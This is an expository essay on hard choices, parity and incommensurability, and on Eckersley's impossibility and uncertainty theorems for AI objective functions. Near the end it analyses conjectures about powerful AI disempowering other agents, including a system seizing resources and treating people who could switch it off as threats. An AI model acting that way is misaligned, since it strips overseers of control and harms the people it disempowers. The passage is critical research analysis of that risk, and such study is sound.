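# Incommensurable values and hard choices in machine decision-making

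## Hard choices and the assumption that options can be ranked

A hard choice, in the philosophical sense, is a choice between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual example is choosing a career. Someone who could become a lawyer or a musician may know all she needs about both lives, think neither better for her, and still feel that tossing a coin would be the wrong way to decide. Decision theorists noticed this pattern in the 1950s, and philosophers have since debated it under the names incommensurability, incomparability and parity.

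Most software that makes or recommends decisions has no way to represent such cases. Its designers give it an objective function, such as a reward, utility or loss function, which assigns one number to each outcome. The program then searches for the outcome with the highest number, or the lowest if the number represents a cost. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the program must rank one option above the other or treat them as tied. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang regards this as a defect and wants machines that can recognise hard choices. Whether she is right depends partly on what a hard choice is, and philosophers disagree about that.

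### Units, comparisons and parity

Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement, but a missing unit cannot by itself make a choice hard. The word comes from Greek mathematics. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, although no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the square to show that two things can lack a common unit and still have an obvious order. The same is true of goods. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) compares a slice of apple pie with a lifetime achievement. No unit measures what each adds to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly adds more, so the choice between them is easy.

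Incomparability is a stronger claim than incommensurability. Two options are incomparable when no positive comparison of their value holds, only negative ones such as "not better" and "not worse". Options are always compared in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. A career in banking may be better than one in design for income but not better as a career overall.

Chang proposes that two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Accepting parity means giving up trichotomy, the thesis that if two options are comparable, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.

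Philosophers use these terms inconsistently. In the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, two options are "incommensurable" if neither is better and they are not equally good, regardless of what units exist for measuring them. Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the modern debate, used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably. Chang uses "hard choice" only for cases of parity. The wider definition of a hard choice given at the start leaves open which relation, if any, holds between the options.

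Whether a choice is hard in this sense does not depend on how painful it is. Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, points out that a choice between a lemon tart and an eclair can have the same structure as a choice between careers, though it would trouble almost no one. Cutting off an arm to save one's life is dreadful, but the better option is clear, so the choice is not hard.

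### The small-improvement argument

The main reason for believing in hard choices is a short argument that compares one option with two versions of another. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Raz used it in 1986 for a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang gave it the name "small improvement argument". Her dessert version in *Hard Choices* runs as follows, where the only question is what tastes better to the diner now:

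1. The apple pie is neither better nor worse than the lemon sorbet.
2. The pie with whipped cream is better than the pie without.
3. The pie with whipped cream is not better than the sorbet.
4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good. If they were, whatever is better than the pie would also be better than the sorbet, and the pie with cream would beat the sorbet, contrary to step 3.
5. So the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse than it and not equally good.

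Step 4 relies on what Chang calls the substitutability of equality, the principle that equally good items can replace each other in any comparison made in the same respect. Most of the dispute concerns steps 1 and 3. The improvement must be real in the respect being compared, so adding a dollar to the pie does not count if the comparison isn't about money. If one dollop of cream is too little for the diner to notice, Chang makes the improvement larger by adding a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon.

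Chang cites work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) as evidence that people make this combination of judgements. This counts against the suspicion that philosophers invented the combination, but it does not show that the judgements are true.

The argument also provides a practical way to test whether two options are equal, which is to improve one of them slightly. Even a slight improvement would settle a tie, so if the choice stays open, the options were not equal.

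### Four explanations of the pattern

**Ignorance.** Donald Regan held that if two items are described well enough for the question of their value to make sense, either one is better or they are precisely equal. On this view, steps 1 and 3 cannot both be true, and people accept both because they cannot see small differences in value. The best argument for this view is that the judgements are complex. Comparing a legal career with a musical one means adding up many considerations over many years, so a person could easily fail to notice that one is slightly better, and still fail to notice after a slight improvement.

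Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, also argue for trichotomy, but from the logic of comparative words. Someone who hears that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary "glofer" than Fred knows that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means, so transitivity appears to belong to comparatives in general. They argue that another principle holds just as generally: if two things can each be assessed for being F at all, then one of them is at least as F as the other. If they are right, no pair of options is a counterexample to trichotomy, which rules out both incomparability and Chang's parity (they count her as a defender of incomparability in their technical sense). But the principle doesn't determine which option is better. Someone who accepts it still needs ignorance, or vagueness, to explain why a small improvement to one option doesn't seem to make it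 better than the other.

Chang uses the dessert example to answer the appeal to ignorance. The diner is the authority on what tastes better to her now, give or take a margin of error, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. Chang makes the same point with a medical choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, where the patient decides which hurts more. For choices without such authority, she argues that people need only practical certainty, the confidence that lets someone head to work without going back to check the kitchen lights. The reply is persuasive for tastes and pains. Chang herself presents its extension to careers as an extrapolation, and an employer judging strangers has no first-person authority at all.

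John Broome thinks "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is. For borderline cases of baldness, it is neither true nor false that the man is bald, and counting his hairs would not help. Suppose we take a musical career as the standard and line up legal careers from much worse to much better. In the middle is a zone of legal careers that are not clearly better or worse than the standard. If only one career is in the zone, it equals the standard. If there are several, Broome argues, it is neither true nor false of each that it is better than the standard. Steps 1 and 3 of the small improvement argument are then not true, so the argument fails. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

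This account is attractive because it explains hard choices by vagueness, which everyone already accepts, and so needs no new concepts. Broome goes further and argues that vagueness in a comparative rules out real failures of trichotomy. Several philosophers have produced counterexamples to the "collapsing principle" his argument relies on, but the argument from simplicity does not depend on that principle.

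One of Chang's two objections to the vagueness view, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, is that stipulation can settle a borderline case but not a hard one. Once people stipulate that a borderline bald man is bald, nothing remains to find out. But if someone choosing between careers in banking and interior design stipulates that banking is better, how the careers compare is as open as before. Defenders of the vagueness view attribute the remaining doubt to high stakes, or to the knowledge that sensible people would stipulate differently. Chang replies with the example of a schoolteacher comparing two very different finger paintings. The stakes are low, yet declaring Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's does not make it so. This counts against the appeal to high stakes, but it will hardly persuade someone who thinks the question about the paintings has no further answer.

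Chang's other objection to the vagueness account concerns sequences of choices. A person picks design over banking, then is offered banking without the yearly bonus and picks that over design. Each choice looked reasonable, but she ends up with a worse version of the job she turned down. Chang calls this normative leakage. Vagueness theorists treat the sequence as a mistake, because no single way of making "better" precise supports both choices. Chang thinks it is sometimes not a mistake, since rational people change direction in life and lose something by it. The intuition is shakier here, and many would count the fact that the vagueness account forbids such losses in its favour.

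**Incomparability.** Raz accepts steps 1 to 3 and concludes that the lawyer's and the clarinettist's careers cannot be compared. If one option can only be better than, worse than or as good as another, and none of these holds, there is nothing more to say about their relative value. This view takes people's judgements at face value and adds no fourth way for options to compare.

If two options are incomparable, it is hard to explain how anyone could choose between them for a reason. Raz holds that if a pear and a banana are incomparable, a person can still rationally take the pear because she wants it. Chang objects that if this want already counted in the comparison, Raz counts it twice, and if it did not, bringing it in changes the question. Amartya Sen offers incomparabilists an easier answer, which is that a choice is justified as long as the chosen option is not worse than another. Chang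 (2012) rejects this in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* because she thinks that only a comparison between options can justify choosing one. Her case against incomparability is about as strong as that premise, which a follower of Sen will not accept.

**Parity.** *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) questions trichotomy instead. Weights and lengths allow only more, less and equal, but values have qualities as well as quantities, and Chang sees no reason why they should share the structure of weights. In *Hard Choices*, she describes each comparison by whether the difference between the options favours one of them (has a bias) and whether its magnitude is zero. The magnitude need not be measurable in units. She also matches each relation with a fitting response.

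| Relation of A to B | Bias | Magnitude | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | towards A | not zero | choose A |
| Worse | towards B | not zero | choose B |
| Equally good | none | zero | pick either, by a coin if one likes |
| On a par | none | not zero | commit or drift |
| Incomparable | no difference exists to describe | none | plump for one, outside the reach of reasons |

The sorbet and the pie taste very different, so the difference between them is not zero, as it is between the sorbet and itself, but it favours neither. She suggests that options are on a par when they differ greatly in quality but lie in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is in a lower neighbourhood than a large slice of pie, so it is worse. Parity is also nontransitive. The plain pie is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with the pie and cream, but the two pies are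 not on a par with each other.

Chang has a separate argument for comparability, called the chaining argument. Mozart and Michelangelo are hard to rank for creativity. The argument uses a row of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. A small step up the row should not destroy comparability, so Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this works like the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain counts as a heap. He thinks the argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang foresaw this objection and denied that the phrase is vague.

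The objection matters because Chang's overall case for parity works by eliminating the alternatives, as she says in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*. Any alternative that she fails to rule out weakens that case, and vagueness seems the most likely to remain. Even so, the four accounts agree that people face choices that a small improvement does not appear to settle.

### Why a utility function needs completeness

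Decision theory describes an agent by its preferences. Write x ≽ y for "the agent likes x at least as much as y". A utility function u represents the preferences if

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

Completeness is the axiom that for any two options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, meaning that the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function represents an agent's preferences if x ≽ y exactly when the utility of x is at least as large as that of y. Utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers one is at least as large as the other, so only complete preferences can be represented this way.

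The small-improvement argument shows that a utility function cannot represent a choice that stays unsettled when one option is slightly improved. Suppose an agent prefers neither A nor B, but prefers A+, a slightly improved A, to A. A utility function must treat A and B as tied, so u(A) = u(B). Since u(A+) > u(A), it follows that u(A+) > u(B), and the agent must prefer A+ to B, however small the improvement.

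An engineer can still assign the options numbers that match the existing preferences, with A+ above A. But B also needs a number, which must be higher than, lower than or equal to A's. A program that maximises the number then acts on a comparison between A and B that nobody made. Its output doesn't show whether B scored higher because it was better or only because it had to be given a number.

How common such gaps in ranking are depends on where preferences come from. Tenenbaum takes preferences to come from the ends people pursue, and expects gaps almost everywhere. Someone who wants both dinner and a four-hour film on the same evening can rank films against films and restaurants against restaurants, but may have no way to rank the film against the meal. A better print of the film would improve the evening at the cinema without settling whether to go there or to dinner.

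### Two candidates for one job

Suppose an employer scores applicants out of ten for productivity and for teamwork. Candidate A scores (8, 4) and candidate B scores (5, 8). To get a single number, the employer takes a weighted sum, the commonest form of what engineers call scalarisation, with weight w on productivity and 1 − w on teamwork:

- A: 8w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 4w
- B: 5w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 3w

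A and B tie where 7w = 4, at w ≈ 0.571. B has the higher total below that weight and A above it. A+, who is like A but slightly more productive, scores (8.2, 4), for a total of 4 + 4.2w, and ties with B at w ≈ 0.556.

| Weight on productivity | A | A+ | B | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.80 | 5.89 | 6.65 | B |
| 0.56 | 6.24 | 6.35 | 6.32 | A+ |
| 0.65 | 6.60 | 6.73 | 6.05 | A+ |

An employer who sets w at 0.5 hires B over A, and one who sets it at 0.6 hires A, but each needs a reason for choosing that weight. Suppose the employer has good reasons to reject any weight below 0.45 or above 0.65, and no reason to prefer one weight in between. It then makes sense to call one candidate better than another only if that candidate has the higher total at every acceptable weight. By this rule, A+ is better than A. Neither A nor B is better than the other, and they are not equal, because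 equal candidates would have the same total at every acceptable weight. The same is true of A+ and B, so the improvement doesn't decide between them, and every step of the small-improvement argument holds.

A large improvement would settle the choice. If A's productivity rose from 8 to about 9.9, A would win even at w = 0.45, the weight least favourable to productivity. The size of the improvement needed depends on the width of the range of weights. Pareto methods use no weights and discard an option only if a rival at least matches it on every score and beats it on one or more. They would discard A because of A+, but keep both A+ and B.

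The set of acceptable weights is one way to formalize a hard choice, and it is close to Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account holds that one option is better than another when everyone is rationally required to prefer it, and that two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Each acceptable weight can stand for one permissible set of preferences. But a follower of Broome could use the same interval and treat each weight as one way of making "better candidate" precise, and a follower of Regan could say that one weight in it is correct but nobody knows which. The arithmetic is the same on all three views, so it can't show which is right. It also requires numerical scores for productivity and teamwork that can be traded off at a fixed rate, which anyone who thinks the two values are incommensurable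 may reject.

The accounts do differ over a sequence of choices. An employer who replaces A+ with B, and then B with A, ends up with a worse candidate than she started with. Choosing B over A+ requires a weight below 0.556, and choosing A over B requires one above 0.571, so no single weight supports both choices. A vagueness theorist would conclude that the employer made a mistake, while Chang could allow both choices.

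Chang thinks a person whose options are on a par should either commit or drift. To commit is to put oneself behind some feature of an option, as people do with a spouse or a cause, and so create a new reason for choosing it. A person torn between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and philosophy may then become what they have most reason to do. Reasons that do not depend on the person's will take priority, and the person can create new ones only where those leave the options on a par, so nobody can create a good reason for murder by committing to it. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs no second party, and the person can withdraw it as soon as they can no longer stand behind it. To drift is to choose an option intentionally, for some consideration in its favour, without standing behind any of its features. Someone might drift into law school because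 it is the safe course or because it will please their parents. Chang regards both responses as rational, but only commitment changes what the person has most reason to do. It is a strong claim that an act of will can do that, and Chang defends it by arguing that reasoning would otherwise consist only of discovering what one's reasons already require.

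## Eckersley's theorems on conflicting objectives

The small-improvement argument reveals gaps in a ranking through people's judgments about one pair of options at a time. Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, instead looked for gaps where ethical principles conflict. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018), which he presented at the SafeAI workshop in 2019, he argues that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objective functions in the strict mathematical sense.

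Eckersley has in mind autonomous weapons, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and medical systems that allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money. Such systems trade some people's years of life against other people's quality of life, whether or not their designers say so. He sets aside "trolley problems" about self-driving cars, because a car will almost never foresee such a dilemma without being able to avoid it.

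### A cycle of four populations

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live at different levels of welfare. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox of 1984 showed that plausible principles conflict here, and Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved a series of impossibility theorems in the same spirit. The simplest one in Eckersley's paper combines four conditions, each with the proviso that other things are equal:

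- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Dominance Addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off and new people with positive welfare join them, the result is not worse.
- Inequality Aversion: a loss to the best-off can be made up for by gains to a large enough number of worst-off people, if everyone ends up equal.
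- Egalitarian Dominance: of two equally large populations, a perfectly equal one in which everyone is better off than anyone in the other is better.

In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas reduces the proof to a chain of three comparisons. He numbers welfare levels so that 0 is a neutral life and 1, 2 and 3 are lives barely worth living. Let 100 be an excellent life, and suppose that the population the Quality condition guarantees is 1,000 people at that level.

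| Population | Members | Comparison with the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 at level 100 | 2 is at least as good (Dominance Addition) |
| 2 | 1,000 at level 101 and 99,000 at level 1 | 3 is at least as good (Inequality Aversion) |
| 3 | 100,000 at level 2 | 4 is better (Egalitarian Dominance) |
| 4 | 100,000 at level 3 | 1 is at least as good (Quality) |

The first three comparisons make population 4 better than population 1. Quality makes population 1 at least as good as population 4, so the four conditions contradict each other. Giving up Quality leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people there is a better, much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living.

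The figure of 99,000 is only for illustration. It is the number at which populations 2 and 3 have the same total welfare, 200,000. Inequality Aversion guarantees that some number is large enough, and the proof works whatever that number is.

Inequality Aversion is probably the easiest of the four conditions to doubt. Thomas thinks it gains some of its plausibility from the assumption that small steps, each worth about a gram of chocolate, connect any two levels of welfare. If the difference between an excellent life and a mediocre one mattered categorically more than the difference between two mediocre ones, small gains at the bottom, however many, might not make up for a loss at the top. Someone who believes this can reject the condition and keep a complete ranking.

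Eckersley also uses a longer theorem from Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). In Eckersley's summary, every complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. These include the Repugnant Conclusion, a problem for anyone who maximises total wellbeing, and the Sadistic Conclusion, a problem for anyone who maximises average wellbeing. Adding a great many people who are almost as happy as everyone else can lower the average more than adding a few who suffer horribly, so maximising the average can favour adding the sufferers.

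Eckersley traces both theorems to a conflict between three objectives: raising total wellbeing, raising average wellbeing and avoiding suffering. He expects similar results for freedom, knowledge and other goods, and some already exist for fairness. He suspects that wellbeing has more impossibility theorems than other goods only because people have modelled it mathematically for over a century.

Eckersley is less worried about Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a satisfactory social ranking. Arrow's theorem assumes that one person's welfare can't be compared with another's, and an AI system may not face that restriction. However, Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out that allowing such comparisons, the standard remedy for Arrow's problem, leads directly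 to the population theorems.

### Five responses

Eckersley considers five responses and rejects four of them.

Eckersley argues that these tensions matter even if present systems have little effect on the world, because bureaucracies and decision-support tools already face them, and a chain of small decisions can have consequences nobody would have approved. Human oversight is only a partial remedy, because people overlook ethical principles and trust their tools too much.

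The response deserves more credit than he gives it. The theorems cover all possible populations, and Arrhenius notes that they require an even larger population with very low welfare to be available, however large the last one was. A hospital chooses among a few options for a limited number of patients. It may never face all four populations of a cycle. If it doesn't, a single score could satisfy every condition across the outcomes the hospital can bring about.

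Learning the objective from people's feedback, rather than specifying it by hand, doesn't remove the conflict either. Eckersley thinks such learning may be prudent, but a learned utility function still ranks all four populations, so it must contradict at least one comparison that the four conditions require. The feedback may contain the same conflict, since a supervisor who sees the populations two at a time can endorse every comparison in the cycle.

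Designers could also look for a better trade-off, such as a score that adds average welfare to total welfare multiplied by 0.0001. Population 1 then scores 100 + 10 = 110 and population 4 scores 3 + 30 = 33, as Quality requires. But ten million people at level 3 score 3 + 3,000 = 3,003, almost all of it from the total, so they rank above population 1 and the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Eckersley finds versions of this exchange-rate problem in more elaborate schemes, such as a "parliament" in which ethical theories vote, or a function that gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst.

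Changing a theory to fix one problem also tends to make it violate a different condition. Critical-level utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding the results. In Arrhenius's example, the amount is 10. Ten people with welfare 5 then contribute 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while one person with welfare −10 contributes −20. Under this theory, it is better to add one miserable life than ten that are worth living.

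Many philosophers respond by accepting one of the unwelcome conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a machine while there is so much uncertainty and no political consensus. This is a good reason for engineers not to settle the matter for everyone, but it doesn't suggest that the matter has no answer. A philosopher who finds Huemer's arguments convincing can agree with Eckersley about machines and still believe in a complete ranking.

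The response Eckersley favours is to add explicit mathematical uncertainty to the objective, and he works out two ways of doing it.

### Leaving comparisons undecided

Comparing two outcomes under a partial order has four possible results: better, worse, equal or undecided. If a condition requires y to be at least as good as x, and the order leaves the pair undecided, Eckersley says that the order "uncertainly" satisfies the condition, because it neither ranks y at least as high as x nor ranks x above y.

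One might hope to escape a cycle by leaving a single comparison undecided, but this is impossible. Write x ≤ y for "y is at least as good as x", and suppose the conditions require

w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ … ≤ wₙ and wₙ ≤ w₁.

Suppose every link except the last holds in the order. Then w₁ ≤ wₙ by transitivity, so the pair w₁ and wₙ cannot be undecided. The same reasoning applies whichever link is left out, so at least two links must be undecided.

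An order can satisfy a cycle made up only of "at least as good" links by treating all the outcomes as equally good, so such a cycle is not a contradiction. Arrhenius describes a theory, the Complete Indifference Principle, that treats all populations as equally good and violates only Egalitarian Dominance. Eckersley writes every link of his general cycle as "at least as good", so his statement needs the added assumption that at least one link is strict. His examples meet this assumption, and in the cycle of four populations the strict link is the one from 3 to 4.

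Suppose a designer leaves open the two comparisons that involve population 1, which come from Dominance Addition and Quality. The order must then leave 1 and 3 undecided as well, because ranking them would settle one of the open comparisons. If 3 were at least as good as 1, population 4 would be better than 1, and if 1 were at least as good as 3, it would be at least as good as 2. The system then doesn't rank population 1 against any of the others, but it still ranks 4 above 3. A designer could instead break the cycle by leaving open the comparison between 3 and 4, along with one other, but the system would then no longer rank an outcome as better when the same number of people exist and all of them are better off. Eckersley's proof gives no reason to prefer either choice, so someone has to decide which principles to give up.

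Two gaps are necessary but may not be sufficient, because they break one cycle and the same conditions generate others for different numbers of people and different levels of welfare. Both gaps can also be in comparisons that come from a single principle. For example, another theorem that Thomas reconstructs uses a condition called Quantity, by which a large enough increase in the number of people makes up for a drop of one welfare level. Getting from level 100 to level 2 takes 98 such steps, and Egalitarian Dominance and Quality supply the other two links of the cycle. Both gaps could fall among the 98 steps, in which case only Quantity would have to be given up.

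A more serious limit is that no partial order can satisfy the four conditions as Thomas states them, because his proofs assume that "at least as good as" is transitive but not that it is complete. Arrhenius designed his 1999 theorem to allow for incomparable populations, and he still derives a contradiction from five conditions. The principles therefore remain inconsistent under a partial ranking, but the system can leave a principle unconfirmed where a complete ranking would have to contradict it.

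How much this gains depends on how the principles are worded. Arrhenius usually words Dominance Addition as the claim that the enlarged population is not worse. An undecided comparison between populations 1 and 2 fully satisfies that condition. Eckersley's theorem implies that a second comparison must still be undecided, but then only one of the four conditions is not fully satisfied. If the other conditions also required only "not worse", an order with enough undecided comparisons could satisfy them all. But people who found the conditions plausible probably meant more than "not worse", at least for Egalitarian Dominance.

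Philosophers had considered related ideas before. Eckersley cites Broome's view that the neutral level, the welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, is vague, and thinks this view fits his result. Parfit proposed that some values are only imprecisely comparable. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, distinguishes this from parity, arguing that Parfit gave up units of measurement but kept trichotomy. Arrhenius, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness in Population Axiology*, says that the many earlier attempts to avoid the impossibility results failed, and examines whether incommensurability or vagueness could help.

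### Probabilities over rankings

Eckersley's other proposal keeps complete rankings, but the system assigns a probability to each one instead of committing to any of them. The probability that outcome a is better than outcome b is then the combined probability of all rankings that put a above b. This suits a designer who thinks a correct ranking exists but nobody knows it. It is also convenient for machine learning, since a model can estimate such probabilities from many people's judgements.

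A cycle limits how confident the system can be. Take n constraints that form a cycle, and let vᵢ be the probability that constraint i fails. No ranking can meet all n constraints, so in every ranking at least one fails. The probability that at least one fails is therefore 1. It cannot be larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, so

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ 1.

If every vᵢ were smaller than 1/n, the sum would be smaller than 1. At least one constraint must therefore fail with probability 1/n or more. Eckersley reaches the same bound by a longer argument, setting the probabilities equal and solving for the lowest possible maximum. The workshop version of the paper gives the bound as 1/(n + 1) for a cycle of n + 1 steps, which is the same result.

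A cycle of three options shows that a system can reach the bound. Suppose the constraints are that 1 is better than 2, 2 is better than 3, and 3 is better than 1. The system assigns equal probability to three rankings of these options.

| Ranking | Probability | 1 better than 2 | 2 better than 3 | 3 better than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1/3 | holds | holds | fails |
| 2-3-1 | 1/3 | fails | holds | holds |
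| 3-1-2 | 1/3 | holds | fails | holds |
| Probability of holding | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each of the three constraints fails with probability 1/3, and no other odds could bring all three below 1/3. For the four populations, at least one of the comparisons must fail with probability 1/4 or more.

The bound becomes weaker as cycles grow longer. The cycle built from Quantity has a hundred links. If a system gives equal odds to a hundred rankings that each break a different link, it is 99% confident of every comparison, but the broken link is a Quantity step in 98 of the rankings. A low bound on individual comparisons is therefore compatible with near certainty that the underlying principle fails at some step.

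The bound assumes that the probabilities describe transitive rankings. A neural network trained on pairs of outcomes might assign 95% probability to each of the three constraints above. The probabilities of failure would then add up to 15%, but for transitive rankings they must add up to at least 100%. Eckersley points out that nobody could interpret such outputs as probabilities over well-defined rankings, and that the system's preferences would contradict each other. An engineer who knows of a cycle could test a trained model by checking this sum.

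### Choosing without a ranking

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty for partial orders is how an agent should act when its order leaves it undecided between options. He says the system could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better option, treat the undecided options as equally good, or, if it is very capable, do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal, though some will be workable in a given application.

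Several have obvious drawbacks. Doing nothing is also a choice with an outcome. If a hospital system refuses to allocate the last bed, a patient goes without it. Asking a human passes the conflict to someone who, according to Eckersley, may overlook important principles. A system can treat undecided options as equally good in order to pick one, but it must not record them as equal in its ranking. In the example above, the system left population 1 undecided against both 3 and 4. If 1 were equal to both, 3 and 4 would be equal to each other, but the system ranks 4 higher. Whether others could exploit a system with gaps in its ranking is a separate question.

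Probabilities allow more flexible rules. A system can choose at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, giving more likely ones a higher chance. Or it can take the action most likely to be best if that action's probability exceeds the next highest by some margin δ, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the three rankings in the table are equally likely, each outcome has a 1/3 probability of being best, so a system following the second rule asks for supervision.

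The rule can go wrong in a less obvious way when the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Outcome 1 is now the most likely to be best, by a margin of 0.1, so a system with δ = 0.05 would choose it. But outcome 3 is probably better than outcome 1, because it ranks higher in the other two rankings, which have a combined probability of 0.6. Comparing the outcomes two at a time would not help, because 1 is probably better than 2, 2 is probably better than 3, and 3 is probably better than 1. The designer also has to choose δ, which determines how often a human is involved.

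Eckersley accepts that any such rule will sometimes violate the constraints, if only through inaction. He defends drawing at random on the grounds that the violations will not systematically favour one objective over another, which he thinks is closer to how wise and cautious people handle dilemmas. This makes sense for a long series of decisions, but it is harder to defend to one of two similar patients who were treated differently because of the draw.

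### Certainty and power over others

Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful AI. They concern instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt some of the same sub-goals. Other people might obstruct almost any specific objective, so an agent that pursues one may have reason to take away their power to do so.

The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" holds that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended (always valuing more of something) will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" holds that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do so unless those other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley supports both conjectures with an analogy to totalitarian political movements, which have often claimed moral certainty, but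 he offers no proof or experiment. He concedes that "almost all" needs further definition, because an objective could be finely tuned to protect other agents.

Eckersley's own formalism creates a difficulty for his conjecture about uncertain agents. If every ranking the system considers possible puts x above y, then x is better than y with probability 1, however uncertain the system is about everything else. Suppose a system is unsure whether to maximise total or average wellbeing, and control over more resources would help with both. Taking control then ranks higher under both objectives, so uncertainty between them gives the system no reason to hold back. People who might switch the system off threaten both objectives, so Eckersley's exception for threats to "a wide range of objectives" would apply to them, and if the exception is that broad, the conjecture excludes very little.

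Uncertainty restrains the system more if some of the rankings it considers value other people's freedom for its own sake, because the system is then also unsure whether to take control. Uncertainty could also restrain the system if it expects to learn from people which objective is right, since it would then have a reason to leave them able to teach it. Both effects depend on what the system is uncertain about, not only on the amount of uncertainty, which is all that Eckersley's theorems measure.

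### Is it uncertainty?

Eckersley uses the word "uncertainty" for two different situations. He notes that when a person cannot say which of two actions is better, existing systems assume that the person doesn't know or is nearly indifferent. He thinks systems must sometimes allow for a third possibility, that the person is torn between objectives that cannot be traded off. Yet he also uses the partial order to represent comparisons that "cannot be known with certainty", which suggests that an answer exists but isn't known. Both situations differ from uncertainty about what an action will cause. *Population Ethics under Risk* considers the hope that this kind of uncertainty might stop some of the conditions from applying.

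Chang objects to treating hard choices as uncertainty, although she doesn't discuss Eckersley by name. Her argument is about when it is permissible to choose by tossing a coin. A person who is uncertain which option is better is in effect choosing between two black boxes, so nothing in how the options relate forbids a coin toss. She thinks the same is true if the options are incomparable or the comparison is vague. But she holds that when options are on a par, how they relate never makes it permissible to toss a coin. If she is right, a system that classes every undecided comparison as uncertainty will sometimes choose at random when it should not.

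Chang's claim about uncertainty is too general. Someone who thinks one drug is 70% likely to be the better one is not choosing blindly and should normally take that drug. Choosing under uncertainty is like tossing a coin only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Eckersley's rules allow for this, because they follow the probabilities when one option is clearly ahead. Chang's objection is strongest when no option is ahead and further evidence would not change that.

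The best reply for Eckersley is that he needs only a formal notion of gaps in a ranking. He concludes that a high-stakes system shouldn't claim a complete ranking, and this holds whether the gaps come from ignorance, vagueness or parity. The range of acceptable weights in the hiring example was likewise neutral between those explanations. Philosophers have not agreed on one, so engineers would be unwise to build one in. A designer who accepts Chang's view could still use a partial order and attach a different rule to its undecided comparisons, such as handing the choice to a person who can commit to an option.

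This reply works better for partial orders than for probabilities. A partial order distinguishes "equal" from "undecided", but Eckersley's probabilities can give 0.5 for both. For simplicity, he assigns 0.5 to two outcomes that appear exactly equally good, and a system that is undecided between two very different outcomes may also report 0.5. To tell the cases apart, an engineer would have to apply the small-improvement test, which means varying the options and querying the system again. Slightly improving one outcome should raise its probability of being better from 0.5 to 1 if the two were equal, but should hardly change it if the system is undecided.

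A system could also represent doubt and conflict separately. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* shows how to add vagueness to a formal model of value that allows several kinds of incommensurability, and questions Broome's argument that vagueness rules them out. The counterpart in Eckersley's setting would be a probability distribution over partial orders. The system could then be 80% confident that the comparison between two outcomes is undecided and 20% confident that one is better. His bound of 1/n would still apply if an undecided comparison counts as a failure to meet a constraint, because every partial order must reverse at least one link of a cycle or leave at least two undecided. If only reversals count, the bound no longer applies, because the system can avoid them by leaving enough comparisons undecided.

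## Agents with incomplete preferences

An agent that leaves some options unranked can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off, even though no single trade goes against its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer A to B. Someone then offers A− for B, and it accepts for the same reason. It ends up with A−, although it could have kept A.

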